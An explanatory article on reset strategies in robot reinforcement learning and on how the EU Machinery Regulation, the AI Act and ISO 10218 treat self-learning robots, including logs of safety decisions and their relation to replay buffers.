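Failed resets don't prove that a state is irreversible, because another policy might still find a way back. Leave no Trace therefore has the robot call for help after N failed attempts. If each attempt takes ten seconds and N is 5, a robot at the foot of the ledge tries for 50 seconds before it calls. If N is 1, it calls after ten seconds but sometimes interrupts a person unnecessarily. Eysenbach and colleagues advise choosing N according to how burdensome a manual reset is.

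They also assume that the robot can return from at least one of the states with maximum reward. This holds for moving a block, but not for cracking an egg, where success is irreversible.

SERL applied the two-policy idea to a physical Franka arm. The forward policy moved an object from the right bin to the left bin, and the backward policy moved it back. Training both took 105 minutes, and they succeeded in all 100 test attempts. The task suits this approach because each policy undoes the other's move and the bins help keep the object within reach. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not work in every setting.

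More recent methods try to predict which states will require a person to intervene. Failure-Aware RL, tested on a real Franka arm in January 2026, greatly reduced the number of failures that required intervention, but people still had to handle those that remained.

No reset policy can repair a broken glass or a stripped gear. Designers can use a plastic cup during training or keep spare gears, so that a mistake delays the project by minutes instead of ending it. Otherwise, the robot needs prior knowledge to avoid states where such damage can happen.

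### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It binds manufacturers, importers and distributors, and a company that builds a robot for its own warehouse counts as a manufacturer. Cars and aircraft are largely outside its scope. It also exempts machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. The exemption covers a purpose-built test rig but probably not a commercial arm bought by a laboratory.

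Some requirements apply specifically to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must:

- keep the machine within its defined task and movement space
- record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, and keep the data for one year
- allow people to correct the machine at any time, so that it remains safe

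*Mähroboter*, an article on robot mowers in the Austrian newspaper *Heute*, gives an example of the first requirement: a mower that learns in use must not start mowing the pavement as well as the lawn.

Another rule, which covers all machinery, requires the control system to prevent the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. It explicitly includes the machine's learning phase. The A1 changes its policy 20 times a second, too often for anyone to check each version. A manufacturer could realistically comply only by using something the learner can't alter, such as a fixed force limit, a verified filter or a fence, to ensure that no version can do harm.

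The European Union's definition of a hazard leaves room for exploration, because it covers only potential sources of injury or damage to health. A robot that falls onto foam in a closed cell may damage itself without endangering anyone, whereas in a public yard it could fall on a child. The regulation requires the manufacturer to assess in advance the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. It doesn't limit random actions or the number of falls, and it doesn't define "learning phase".

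The rules are stricter if the learned software itself performs a safety function. Safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning are on a list of products that need a conformity assessment involving an independent body. A safety critic that keeps learning and decides when to stop a robot near people would probably be on this list. A control barrier function with a fixed formula would not be, nor would a task policy with no safety function.

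The regulation also ranks protective measures. Manufacturers must first remove hazards through design, then add guards or other protection, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. They may use an emergency stop only as a backup to other protection. The stop must work in every operating mode and must not create additional risks, which matters for a robot that collapses without power. Releasing the stop must not restart the machine.

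### The AI Act and ISO 10218

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act includes a rule for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after sale. Their providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. A learning robot could easily create such a loop, for example when a false alarm from its safety critic keeps it away from a safe path. It is unclear whether a court would call a false alarm a "biased output".

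Article 15 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements don't apply. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements, including those of Article 15, to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European workplace safety rules, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

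The Social Europe opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the gap until then and argues that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent rules specific to AI. This is partly right, because the regulation has no direct counterpart to Article 15's rule on feedback loops, but from January 2027 it will restrict changes during learning and require records of safety decisions. The piece describes a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record to explain why. If the brake's software is self-evolving, the new rules will require a record, but under this provision only national authorities can request it, and the driver and the safety representative gain no right to see it.

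ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. Its first part is for robot manufacturers, and its second is for companies that build robots into working cells. The standard can become binding through a contract, though it isn't a law, and manufacturers can use it to support their risk assessments. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, these assessments must follow current technical standards until the EU's harmonised standards are available. ISO 10218 is mainly about protective functions, such as stops, speed limits and safeguarded spaces. These are useful whether the robot's movements are programmed or learned, but they give designers no guidance on how much a robot may explore.

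### Legal records and replay buffers

Neither the Machinery Regulation's requirements for control systems nor Article 15 prescribes how a robot should store dangerous experience for learning, which policy should train on it or how often. ISO 10218 focuses on protective functions, so it is unlikely to contain such rules. Manufacturers can therefore choose how many buffers to use, provided that the machine stays safe.

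The legally required record of safety decisions serves a different purpose from a replay buffer and has to last a year, whereas the buffer may overwrite its oldest entries within a day. A filter that checked 20 actions a second around the clock would make about 630 million decisions in a year. The European Union's rule doesn't specify how much detail to record about each one. A record that an action was "blocked" might help an inspector, but a safety critic would also need the state and the action to learn from it.

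Manufacturers must also enable a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and keep it for five years after each upload. In January 2026, industry groups asked the Commission to postpone this requirement because it was unclear and lacked harmonised standards (CECIMO, *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation*). The consolidated text of 29 May still contained it. It is also unclear whether each update counts as a new "version" when a safety critic updates itself on the robot, perhaps many times a second.

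Both logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. This could prohibit manufacturers from training a robot on the logs, or it could only prohibit authorities from using them for anything else. Under either reading, a manufacturer can still store data from the same falls and near misses in a separate replay buffer.
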